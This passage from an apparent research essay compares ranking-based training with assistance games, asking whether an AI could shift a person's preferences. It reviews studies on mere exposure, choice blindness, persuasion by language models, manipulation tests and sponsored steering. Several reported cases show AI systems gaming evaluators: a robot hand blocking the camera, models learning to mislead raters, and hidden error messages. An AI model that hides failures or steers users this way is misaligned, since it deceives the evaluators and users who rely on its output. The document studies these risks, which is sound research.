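θₜ₊₁ ~ P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Call a preference reachable if at least one policy available to the AI gives the person some chance of having it by the end. Let Π_rank be the set of policies available under ranking and Π_game the set available in the assistance game. Suppose that every policy in Π_rank is also in Π_game, and that it affects the person in the same way in both. Now take any preference that is reachable under ranking. Some policy in Π_rank leads to it with a probability above zero. That policy is also in Π_game, so the same preference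 is reachable in the game. Therefore:

Reach(Π_rank) ⊆ Reach(Π_game)

A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose that, under ranking, the AI's best policy for making the diner prefer lasagne succeeds 15% of the time. In the game it can follow that policy or any other, so its best chance of success is at least 15%. If some remark works better, that chance might rise to 40%.

The proof shows that the set can't shrink, but not that it grows. If the diner ignored everything the AI said, its remarks would add nothing to the set. Hofstätter's argument still depends on the premise that remarks shift preferences, which only evidence about people can support.

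Richer interaction also makes good outcomes reachable as well as bad ones, and it can't reduce the AI's ability to leave her preferences alone. If the policy with the least effect under ranking changes them 8% of the time, the game offers a policy that changes them at most 8% of the time, and it may offer some that change them less often. For example, the AI can ask whether she minds hearing what other guests eat, and not mention it if she does.

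We also can't infer which policy the AI will follow from the size of the set of preferences it can reach. In his follow-up, Hofstätter assumes that beliefs are "stable", meaning that an action is unlikely to change them unless it is meant to. He compares this to a safe, which random tinkering is unlikely to open but a deliberate attempt may. One random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but a thief with something to gain will look for the code. Hofstätter admits that stability is an oversimplification, since a single piece of information can be harmful even if nobody meant it to be. But if people's beliefs are roughly stable, a larger set of reachable preferences is dangerous mainly when the AI has an incentive to search it. Laidlaw and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Hofstätter's, and favour assistance games partly because they expect them to remove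 incentives for deception.

The proof also assumes that the ranking policies are available in the game, which is often false. Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning can be written as an assistance game, but this guarantees only that some assistance game contains everything the ranking AI can do. A particular game may leave much of it out. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* analyses a game in which the assistant sees one action by the person each round and replies with one of its own. If its only possible replies are to chop or to bake, it can never show her two finished dinners to compare.

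Some ways of influencing the diner may work only under ranking. An AI that cooks out of her sight can make a hundred dinners and show her only the failed pizzas. In the shared kitchen, she could take out the dough and bake a good pizza herself. Hiding the burnt side of a lasagne from the camera would also be harder with her standing next to the oven. Even when the same action is available in both kitchens, it may affect her differently, because she can object or ask a question in the shared kitchen but can only rank dinners in the other.

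The condition can also fail when the number of rounds differs, since a thousand comparisons may influence preferences that one evening of conversation can't. Researchers could test Hofstätter's claim by comparing the ranking kitchen with a version that adds only remarks, using similar diners and the same number of dinners. If they rewarded the AI in both versions for getting diners to prefer lasagne, any difference in its success would measure the extra opportunity that remarks provide. They would need a separate experiment, without that reward, to find out whether the AI would try to change anyone's preferences.

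## Whether ranking leaves preferences alone

Hofstätter's comparison depends on a diner keeping roughly the same preferences when she only watches and ranks. Psychologists have found that both looking and choosing can change what people like. But a person's rankings can also change while her wants stay the same, and it is easy to confuse a change in rankings with a change in wants.

### New rankings from the same wants

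Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people rank so that their choices would fit one of two rules. Participants learned a driving game in which reaching the goal earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, each move loses a point or two, and a coin adds one. They then compared pairs of short clips of the game.

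The score rule, which the Bradley-Terry formula also assumes, favours the clip that has collected more points so far. The decision rule favours the clip whose moves come closest to the best available ones. Suppose that in one clip the van picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, and in another it heads for the goal and collects nothing. The score rule favours the first clip, and the decision rule favours the second.

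In the display experiment, participants saw the quantity that one of the rules uses next to each clip. In the teaching experiment, they learned a rule and practised it. In the question experiment, the researchers only reworded the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicts correctly, first in the control group and then in the group pushed towards that rule.

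| Experiment | Participants per group | Score rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Every change was statistically significant except the last, which was slightly in the wrong direction. The teaching and question experiments were very small. The researchers also discarded the data of many people who misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. The teaching experiment also changed the question. People who had learned the score rule had to say which path had the highest score so far, so it is not surprising that they followed the rule.

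Two follow-ups with ten people per group had mixed results. When people learned a rule in the driving game and then ranked clips of a different game, the score rule's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, but the decision rule's stayed at about 73%. Hatgis-Kessell's team suspect that the decision rule tired people. In a version of the driving game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people towards the rule it was meant to favour.

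These experiments do not show that anyone came to want something new. The researchers gave all participants the same point values, tested whether they understood them, and tried to change only how they used them. The researchers also considered whether some groups had learned the points better. If one had, its choices should have fitted both rules best, but no group's did. After the teaching experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with their rule, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for the decision rule and 4.2 for the score rule, so people taught the score rule seem to have applied it while only partly agreeing with it.

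A person's rankings can therefore change a lot while her reward function stays the same. If the diner starts to rank lasagne first after the designers add a health score to the screen, she may only be giving more attention to something she already cared about. The designers also control the screen and the question. An AI that only cooks can't reword the question, but an AI that writes text for ranking could draw attention to whatever its text does well.

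### Looking at the same thing again

The most direct challenge to the premise is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, without any argument or reward. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin et al., 2015), participants smelled and rated odours in several sessions. Their ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours, but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

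If repeated exposure affects preferences for dinners as it does for odours, a diner who keeps encountering both dishes might come to value lasagne at more than 6 while still valuing pizza at 10. The gap would narrow even though the AI had said nothing.

However, the effect doesn't keep growing with more exposure. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of exposure to fictitious news and voting, about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, and for some kinds of material the effect reverses, especially at 30 or more. A thousand comparisons would therefore not each shift a person's preferences by the same amount.

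The exposure effect also seems to depend on awareness and duration. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports an effect when people were aware of what they saw, and none when they were not. It also cites a meta-analysis by Bornstein in which exposures of less than a second had stronger effects than longer ones. However, in one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 students viewed portraits for half a second each, and their ratings gave no evidence of an exposure effect. A person ranking clips is aware of them, but even the short clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds.

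These experiments also differ from ranking in that they repeat the same odour or face, whereas someone who ranks an AI's work mostly sees new episodes. The diner gets a different lasagne each time, and a person who compares chat replies may never read the same one twice. A style or a type of dish can still recur, and an AI that cooks lasagne nine nights out of ten makes it very familiar. But applying the experiments to such cases means assuming that people come to like a repeated style the way they come to like a repeated picture.

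### Choosing, and being told what you chose

Ranking involves choosing, and choosing may itself change what a person likes. In the classic test, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. One explanation is that turning down something good is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by adjusting how much they like each item.

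Chen and Risen pointed out a statistical flaw in this design. Suppose a diner's true liking is 8 for pizza and 6 for lasagne, but her ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 7. She is then likely to choose pizza, because she already likes it more. If her second ratings are accurate, they will be 8 and 6, so her ratings will have moved two points apart even though her liking for each dish hasn't changed.

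To avoid this problem, researchers made the choice independent of what the subjects liked. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of these methods, describes experiments by Egan and colleagues in which four-year-old children chose without knowing what the objects were, and monkeys had only the illusion of choosing. The review's simulations show that such choices don't create the false gap, but according to the review, the experiments have other shortcomings that make them hard to interpret.

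*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a more telling experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, in which adults chose between dummy options while believing that they were deciding subliminally. Participants then gave higher ratings to the supposedly chosen items, but only if they believed that they had made the choice themselves and that a computer had not made it for them.

This matters for ranking because the diner makes a choice in every comparison and regards it as hers. An AI that never made a good pizza could have her pick lasagne over burnt dishes hundreds of times. If each pick made her slightly fonder of lasagne, the AI would be shifting her preferences while showing her only finished dinners. Sharot's result suggests this is possible, but we can't tell from it whether the effect accumulates or how long it lasts.

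Stronger evidence of later change comes from experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the experimenters covertly handed them the other face, and people often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* notes that the same trick has worked with flavours of jam. It suggests that people lack direct access to their reasons and work out what they like partly from what they seem to have chosen.

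Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to ranking AI replies. Fifty people chose the better of two replies and then justified their choice on a separate page. The page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one four times per person. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had preferred an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its accurate information.

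Wu switched the replies after people had chosen. A normal system would have recorded the original choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for ordinary ranking. The experiment shows how poorly people keep track of their choices, but it did not measure whether they later preferred the reply they had defended.

Other experiments did test for later effects. Wu cites one in which experimenters switched people's choices between faces, and the switch carried over into later choices. In another, switching people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. *The right face at the wrong place* also found a change in preference after false feedback. It lists several possible causes, including better memory for things people think they chose and a wish to be consistent. If people repeat a supposed choice only to be consistent, their choices could change before what they like does.

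These are the clearest cases in which an experimenter changed someone's preference without arguing for anything. But the experimenters had to deceive people about their own choices, which an AI that only cooks dinners can't do. The software that records her rankings could, and so could an AI that talks, by telling her she picked the lasagne last time when she hadn't.

### Standards that change during grading

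A person may also change how she judges as she reviews the AI's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers who graded the output of language models, and found what it calls criteria drift. The developers revised their criteria quickly, helped by engaging with the outputs. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes.

The criteria depended partly on the particular outputs people saw, so a different model could lead the same person to different criteria. For example, a diner who has never thought about the edges of a lasagne might start to insist on crisp ones after eating ten soggy lasagnes.

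This could happen in more than one way. She may always have liked crisp edges and only now have found words for it, in which case ranking has uncovered a preference. Or the soggy dinners may have made her care about edges more than she otherwise would, which would be a preference shift. She could also lower her standards and give top marks to a lasagne that is just less soggy than the rest. We can't tell from her marks alone which of these has happened. *Who Validates the Validators?* also leaves open whether people's criteria would stop changing if they graded for an hour or two.

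People may also rank differently for strategic reasons. Hatgis-Kessell's team cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. A diner who always ranks the vegetarian dish first might do so only because they think an AI should cook less meat.

### A better rating for a worse result

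Misleading the evaluator is the best-documented risk of ranking. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences*, about a method Christiano and colleagues published, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People judged the video, and training reinforced whatever looked right to them. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

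The evaluators never stopped wanting the object to be grasped and were only mistaken about what had happened. Similarly, if the AI could disguise every failed pizza until the diner had ranked it, pizza would get an average rating of 10 while still being worth 7 to her.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories they used two reward models, a specific one that imitated people's earlier judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people tend to write only a few simple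 tests.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer and ten students ten minutes to check each program. They paid both groups more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators had a fixed reason to want the truth. The table shows how training the model changed their verdicts.

| Task | Change in approval | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
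| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Training made the story model better at inventing evidence and at keeping a false argument consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless.

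Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs. The training code cut the stories so short that in roughly 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models were never given the stories. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, although the Wen paper doesn't mention this.

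Chandna's team repeated the training with the full stories, the general reward model, and a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

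They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary training would have this effect, and the models are several generations old.

Two other studies had results consistent with Wen's. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's replies earned the top rating after reinforcement learning from human feedback, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a marketplace task, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). In a study with human participants, *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary training with training on hindsight feedback, which accounts for how things turn out.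 The model trained on hindsight feedback received higher later ratings from participants and led to better outcomes for them.

Hindsight also helps to distinguish a rating error from a preference shift. If a diner ranked a lasagne first only because she couldn't see its burnt base, she should change her ranking once she sees it.

Developers can easily overlook rating errors. Wu fitted reward models to comparisons after reversing a random share of them. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap in reward between preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the comparisons for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Reversing the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clear ones. But the rating errors a misleading AI causes aren't random, so these thresholds may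 not apply to them.

### How far the premise holds

Ranking things can change a person's preferences. People can come to like something more because they have seen it repeatedly or because they believe they chose it. A diner who ranks dinners for weeks could easily end up with slightly different tastes, even if the AI never speaks and nobody intends the change.

A weaker version of the premise is still plausible, in which an AI that submits only finished, wordless work has little control over how those tastes change. The most striking changes came when experimenters lied to people about what they had chosen, which an AI can't do if it only submits such work for ranking. It can repeat a dish or pair it with bad alternatives, but none of these experiments tested whether a learning system could use such methods to bring about a particular preference. The premise is much less secure for ranked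 text, because the text can itself contain remarks.

Even a small shift in the diner's preferences could matter if two options are close. Lasagne becomes the better dish for the AI to cook once she values it at about 7.4 instead of 6, even though she would still rank a good pizza first about 93% of the time.

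## Whether remarks and questions change what people want

In the shared kitchen, Hofstätter worries mostly about what the AI says. He expects that a diner may come to want lasagne because the AI has mentioned how healthy or popular it is. Researchers have tested remarks about health and popularity on people choosing food, and others have tested clarifying questions and whole conversations with AI systems. People often choose or say something different afterwards, but clear changes in what they want are harder to find.

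### Telling people what is popular

*Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2007) describes an experiment in nine branches of a Szechuan restaurant chain in Beijing. In five branches, some tables got a plaque naming the five dishes that had sold best there the week before, and the other tables got none. The menu had about 60 hot dishes, so customers might order a dish from the plaque just because they had noticed it. To check for this, four other branches used a plaque that named five "sample dishes" without mentioning popularity. Three of these were the branch's best-sellers.

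The researchers analysed 12,895 bills from the experiment and the week before it. Parties without a plaque ordered any given top-five dish about 16% of the time. With the popularity plaque, the figure was 2.1 percentage points higher, or 3 points higher in an analysis that also allowed for what the same tables had ordered the previous week. The sample plaque added less than one point, too little to distinguish from chance. In the published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) report a relative increase of 13 to 20% from the popularity plaque.

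We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that diners' choices follow the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. The rise from 16.2% to 18.3% is then equivalent to adding about 0.15 to the dish's value. If that much were added to lasagne's value, a diner who likes pizza and lasagne equally would pick lasagne 54% of the time instead of 50%. A diner who values pizza at 10 and lasagne at 6 would pick it 2.1% of the time instead of 1.8%. Hofstätter's diner strongly prefers pizza, so a remark of this strength would have almost no effect on her choice.

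The customers probably took the plaque as information. Fang told Duke Today (2009) that people with too much information to sort through look to what others in the same position have chosen. This fits modest evidence that the plaque had more effect on occasional customers, who knew the menu less well. It also fits the finding that customers who saw the popularity ranking reported enjoying their meal more, while those who saw the sample dishes did not. If Fang is right, the plaque changed what customers believed about the dishes without changing how much they wanted good food.

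However, the experiment did not separate learning from conformity. Cai and colleagues assumed that diners felt little pressure to eat what strangers had ordered the previous week. They expect conformity to matter more for things people enjoy sharing, like music. A remark about what the diner's own friends are eating might therefore work differently from one about past guests. The data also consist of separate bills rather than customers' histories, so we can't tell from them whether anyone ordered differently on the next visit.

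### Drawing attention to health

In *Focusing Attention on the Health Aspects of Foods Changes Value Signals*, Hare, Malmaud and Rangel had non-dieters in a brain scanner choose between foods. They made healthier choices when a cue directed their attention to how healthy the foods were. The researchers treat activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region, as a signal of how much someone values a food when choosing it. This signal responded more to the foods' healthiness when the health cue was given.

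A cue like this needn't tell anyone anything new about the food. In the earlier example, a remark that informs the diner changes a dish's health score, while a cue that directs her attention seems to change how much weight she gives to health. The cue's effect is therefore more plausibly a change in what she wants.

But Hare and colleagues report healthier choices when the cue was present. If the diner's weight on health goes from 1 to 3.5 while the AI talks about health, lasagne is worth 11 to her. If the weight goes back to 1 when they change the subject, lasagne is worth 6 again. The temporary increase would be enough to change tonight's order, but most people wouldn't say she had acquired a new preference.

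A health remark could also backfire, because many people suspect that healthy food tastes worse. If the diner hears that lasagne is healthy and raises its health score from 2 to 4, but lowers the taste she expects from 4 to 1, its value to her falls from 6 to 5. An AI trying to get her to choose lasagne would need to know whether she expects healthy food to taste worse.

The closest test of a conversation about health comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health studies, participants read about two made-up food supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. One was more effective, and the other had less risk of side effects. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100. A third of them then turned over cards with reviews that favoured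 one supplement. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one. In half of the chats, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or social pressure.

Without the instruction to manipulate, the chat was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference that people already leaned towards. With the instruction, it was more likely than the cards to reverse a preference. Neither version significantly changed how many people would give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or ask to speak to a health adviser. Nobody had ever taken these supplements, so participants' preferences could only reflect what they thought the supplements would do for them. A diner who has eaten a hundred pizzas knows much more about what she likes, so a remark should change her preference less.

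### What a question does besides asking

Clarifying questions are valued because they help an AI find out what someone wants. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to people after they answer them. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or arranging a dinner, and each task had three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences and then based its reply on their answers. For the other half, it replied immediately, and the preferences that the requirements left open were set at random.

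Each person saw three replies, two of which broke one of the requirements. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it herself, then recommend one that she could install herself but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
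| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, although they did not trust it more. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, since the replies they got suited them better. But they pointed out the broken requirement in only 23% of replies when the assistant had asked about the relevant part of the task, compared with 37% when it hadn't. Perhaps they assumed that the assistant had dealt with the parts it asked about, or perhaps a paragraph that suited their taste gave them less reason to reread it.

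Suppose the diner has said that she doesn't want mushrooms. The AI asks if she would like a thick or a thin crust, she says thin, and it makes a thin pizza with mushrooms. On this evidence, the neutral question about the crust may make her less likely to complain, even if nobody meant it to. She still doesn't want mushrooms, so her silence would be a rating error rather than a preference shift. But in an assistance game, the AI also learns from what she doesn't complain about, and may conclude that she is happy with mushrooms.

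A leading question gives the AI more ways to influence a person's answer than a neutral one does. "Pizza or lasagne?" names both dishes and leaves the choice open. "Shall we have the healthier lasagne?" claims that lasagne is healthier, draws attention to health, and proposes one dish, so the diner has to object if she wants the other. The claim may change her beliefs, and the attention to health may briefly change how much she cares about it. The proposal may change only her answer, because she would rather not argue. Wording doesn't always have much influence, though, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when they reworded the question in their ranking experiments.

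If a leading question changes only the diner's answer, the AI learns less from it. In the earlier example, once the diner has taken out the dough, the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that she is a pizza lover. A neutral question, answered truthfully, gives dinner an expected value of 7.5, compared with about 6.5 if the AI doesn't ask. If 30% of pizza lovers would politely agree to the healthier lasagne when asked a leading question, the expected value is 7.2, because those diners get a lasagne dinner worth 5.7 to them instead of a pizza dinner worth 7. After a "yes", there is still a 55% chance that she is a pizza lover. An AI that took the answer at face value would put this chance at zero and carry the mistake into later dinners.

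### Conversation compared with a single message

Hofstätter's argument is about conversation as a whole, so it matters whether people change more when an AI talks with them than when they read a fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which a language model argued for one side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model.

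Conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the fixed message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5, increases of 41% and 52%. The message alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, around two thirds of what a conversation did. This matters for ranking too, because an AI that submits text for comparison can write 200 persuasive words as easily as one that chats, although a person comparing two texts may read them more critically.

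Other experiments found no advantage for conversation. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 915 American adults who had never been screened for this cancer to one of four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4.1, which used a counselling method meant to help people find their own reasons to change. Another read a single message by the same model. In both groups, people's intention to take a stool test rose by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for a leaflet by experts. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message, but their intention did not rise significantly more.

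This trial conflicts less with the political experiments than it seems to. For the stool test, the data fit anything from a 3-point disadvantage for the chatbot to an advantage of nearly 5 points, so the chatbot could easily have had the advantage that Hackenburg's team found. For colonoscopy, the plausible range stops at just under 2 points, so an advantage as large as the one Hackenburg's team found is unlikely. Sehgal and colleagues also note that their chatbot mostly supplied facts and rarely explored what people valued, so it may not have made much use of the conversation. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise reports that static and interactive persuasion worked about equally well, and suggests that clear and relevant arguments may matter more than how they are delivered.

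In the DeepMind studies, both versions of the chat were better than cards at strengthening and at reversing people's views when they discussed public policy or chose between two investment funds. This was not true for supplements. Instructing the model to manipulate people usually added little to the effect, even though 30% of its replies about policy then contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9% without the instruction.

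### Why the conversations worked

Hackenburg's team tried several ways of giving models personal information about participants, including their initial opinions, and on average this added only 0.4 points of persuasion. An AI that asks each diner what matters to her, then tells one about health and another about popularity, may therefore gain little from tailoring its remarks. Models instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than models instructed to provide information. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

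A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the same point more directly. It had AI systems compete with people in 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved opinions on UK policies by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still about 4 points behind.

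The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of exchanges stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the lost lead, but the number of checkable claims fell from around 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

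This is partly reassuring for the kitchen case. The AI's advantage came from having a lot to say about subjects on which people lacked information, and it has little to say about lasagne that would matter to someone who knows she prefers pizza. A political opinion also depends heavily on what someone thinks a policy will do. If facts, or claims that look like facts, change her opinion, the simplest explanation is that they changed her beliefs about the policy and that she wants low crime or good hospitals as much as before.

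### Choices people stand by

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that moved sponsored books up the list, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one.

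Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The neutral and promoting chatbots had the same interface and could have made the same remarks, but only the promoting one had an incentive to steer people. The steering was also hard to notice. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered that chatbot's success rate only to 55.5%, which was not a significant change.

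Salvi and colleagues then checked whether people valued the book they had picked by offering them a dollar in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the search engine and the chatbots. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among people who had talked to a promoting chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up. The rest still kept it, which suggests that the chatbot did more than pressure them into a choice they didn't care about. But learning that a book is sponsored doesn't show whether it is good, so they could have kept it because the chatbot had told them something true about it or because they still believed something false. Choosing one book is also weak evidence of what someone will want to read next year.

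The two Hackenburg studies also measured how long their effects lasted. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The same study included an appeal for Save the Children, in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. When the researchers offered the choice again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

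However, an AI that cooks with someone every evening has many chances to change what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects in practice may depend on how often people talk to an AI. Suppose a nightly remark adds 0.05 to the value the diner puts on lasagne, a third of the effect of the restaurant plaque, and the accumulated effect fades steadily by 60% a month. After about eight weeks, she would value lasagne 1.4 more than at the start, enough to make it the better dish for the AI to cook.

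This assumes that the tenth remark works as well as the first, which none of these experiments tested. A remark that informs her probably won't keep working, because she can only learn once that lasagne is healthy. A reminder to think about her health could work every evening. But if it works only while she is thinking about it, the AI would have to keep repeating it, and she would go back to pizza soon after the AI stopped.

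## Incentives when the person's preferences are fixed

An AI that can persuade a diner to want lasagne still needs an incentive to do so. Hofstätter's last premise is that the AI gains when her preferences become easier to satisfy, and whether it does depends on how its designers score it. The case for assistance games is strongest if the AI cannot change what she wants, as the original definition assumes. In that case, it can affect only what she sees, believes and says.

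### What an honest answer is worth

In an assistance game, the AI's score is the value of the dinner to the diner, whatever she says about it. Her answers help the AI only as evidence of what she values. The AI in the earlier example thinks she is equally likely to value pizza at 10 and lasagne at 6, or the reverse, and it spoils 30% of its pizzas but only 5% of its lasagnes. If it doesn't ask, it should cook lasagne, for an average score of 7.6. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can cook her favourite, which raises its average score by 0.65 to 8.25.

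Suppose the AI knows a leading question that gets every diner to say "lasagne". The answer is then uninformative, so the AI cooks lasagne for everyone and is back at 7.6. If the question sways only some of the pizza lovers, the AI loses a proportional part of the 0.65.

| What the AI does | Value to a pizza lover | Value to a lasagne lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks lasagne without asking | 5.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
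| Asks neutrally and gets the truth | 7 | 9.5 | 8.25 |
| Asks a question that sways 30% of pizza lovers | 6.61 | 9.5 | 8.06 |
| Asks a question that sways all of them | 5.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 |

The AI would do better if every diner preferred lasagne, because it rarely spoils lasagne. But getting a pizza lover to say "lasagne" doesn't change what she prefers, so the AI does best by asking neutrally.

An AI that learns from ratings, by contrast, can gain by hiding its mistakes. If a pizza lover rates the AI's pizzas from videos, it can raise their average rating from 7 to 10 by filming every burnt one from the side that isn't burnt, much as the robot hand only appeared to grasp its object. In the assistance game, the camera angle doesn't help the AI, because a burnt pizza is worth 0 to her however it is filmed.

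The AI may gain by revealing its own failures. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe an assistant that installs software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If she can't tell whether it works, running the experiment would give her −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant switches on the error messages, she runs the experiment only when the software works, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares her reward, so it switches the messages on. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by contrast, shows that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages.

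### Tracing an incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this contrast using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the AI's decision, one or more for its score, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow runs from each node to the nodes it directly affects. In such a diagram, the AI can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if the arrows lead from its decision to that variable and on to its score.

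Everitt and colleagues say an AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it would control that variable as a means to a higher score. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to influence her opinions.

In the formal definition, D is the decision, X the variable and U the total score. Let U with the subscript X_d be the score if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while everything else stayed as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

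E[U_{X_d} | what the AI observes] ≠ E[U | what the AI observes]

The AI has an incentive to influence X if using its decision to influence X and nothing else would affect its score. A path in the diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible, and the numbers determine whether it exists and how strong it is. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are.

For the AI that films its pizzas, one path is:

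camera angle → what she sees → her rating → score

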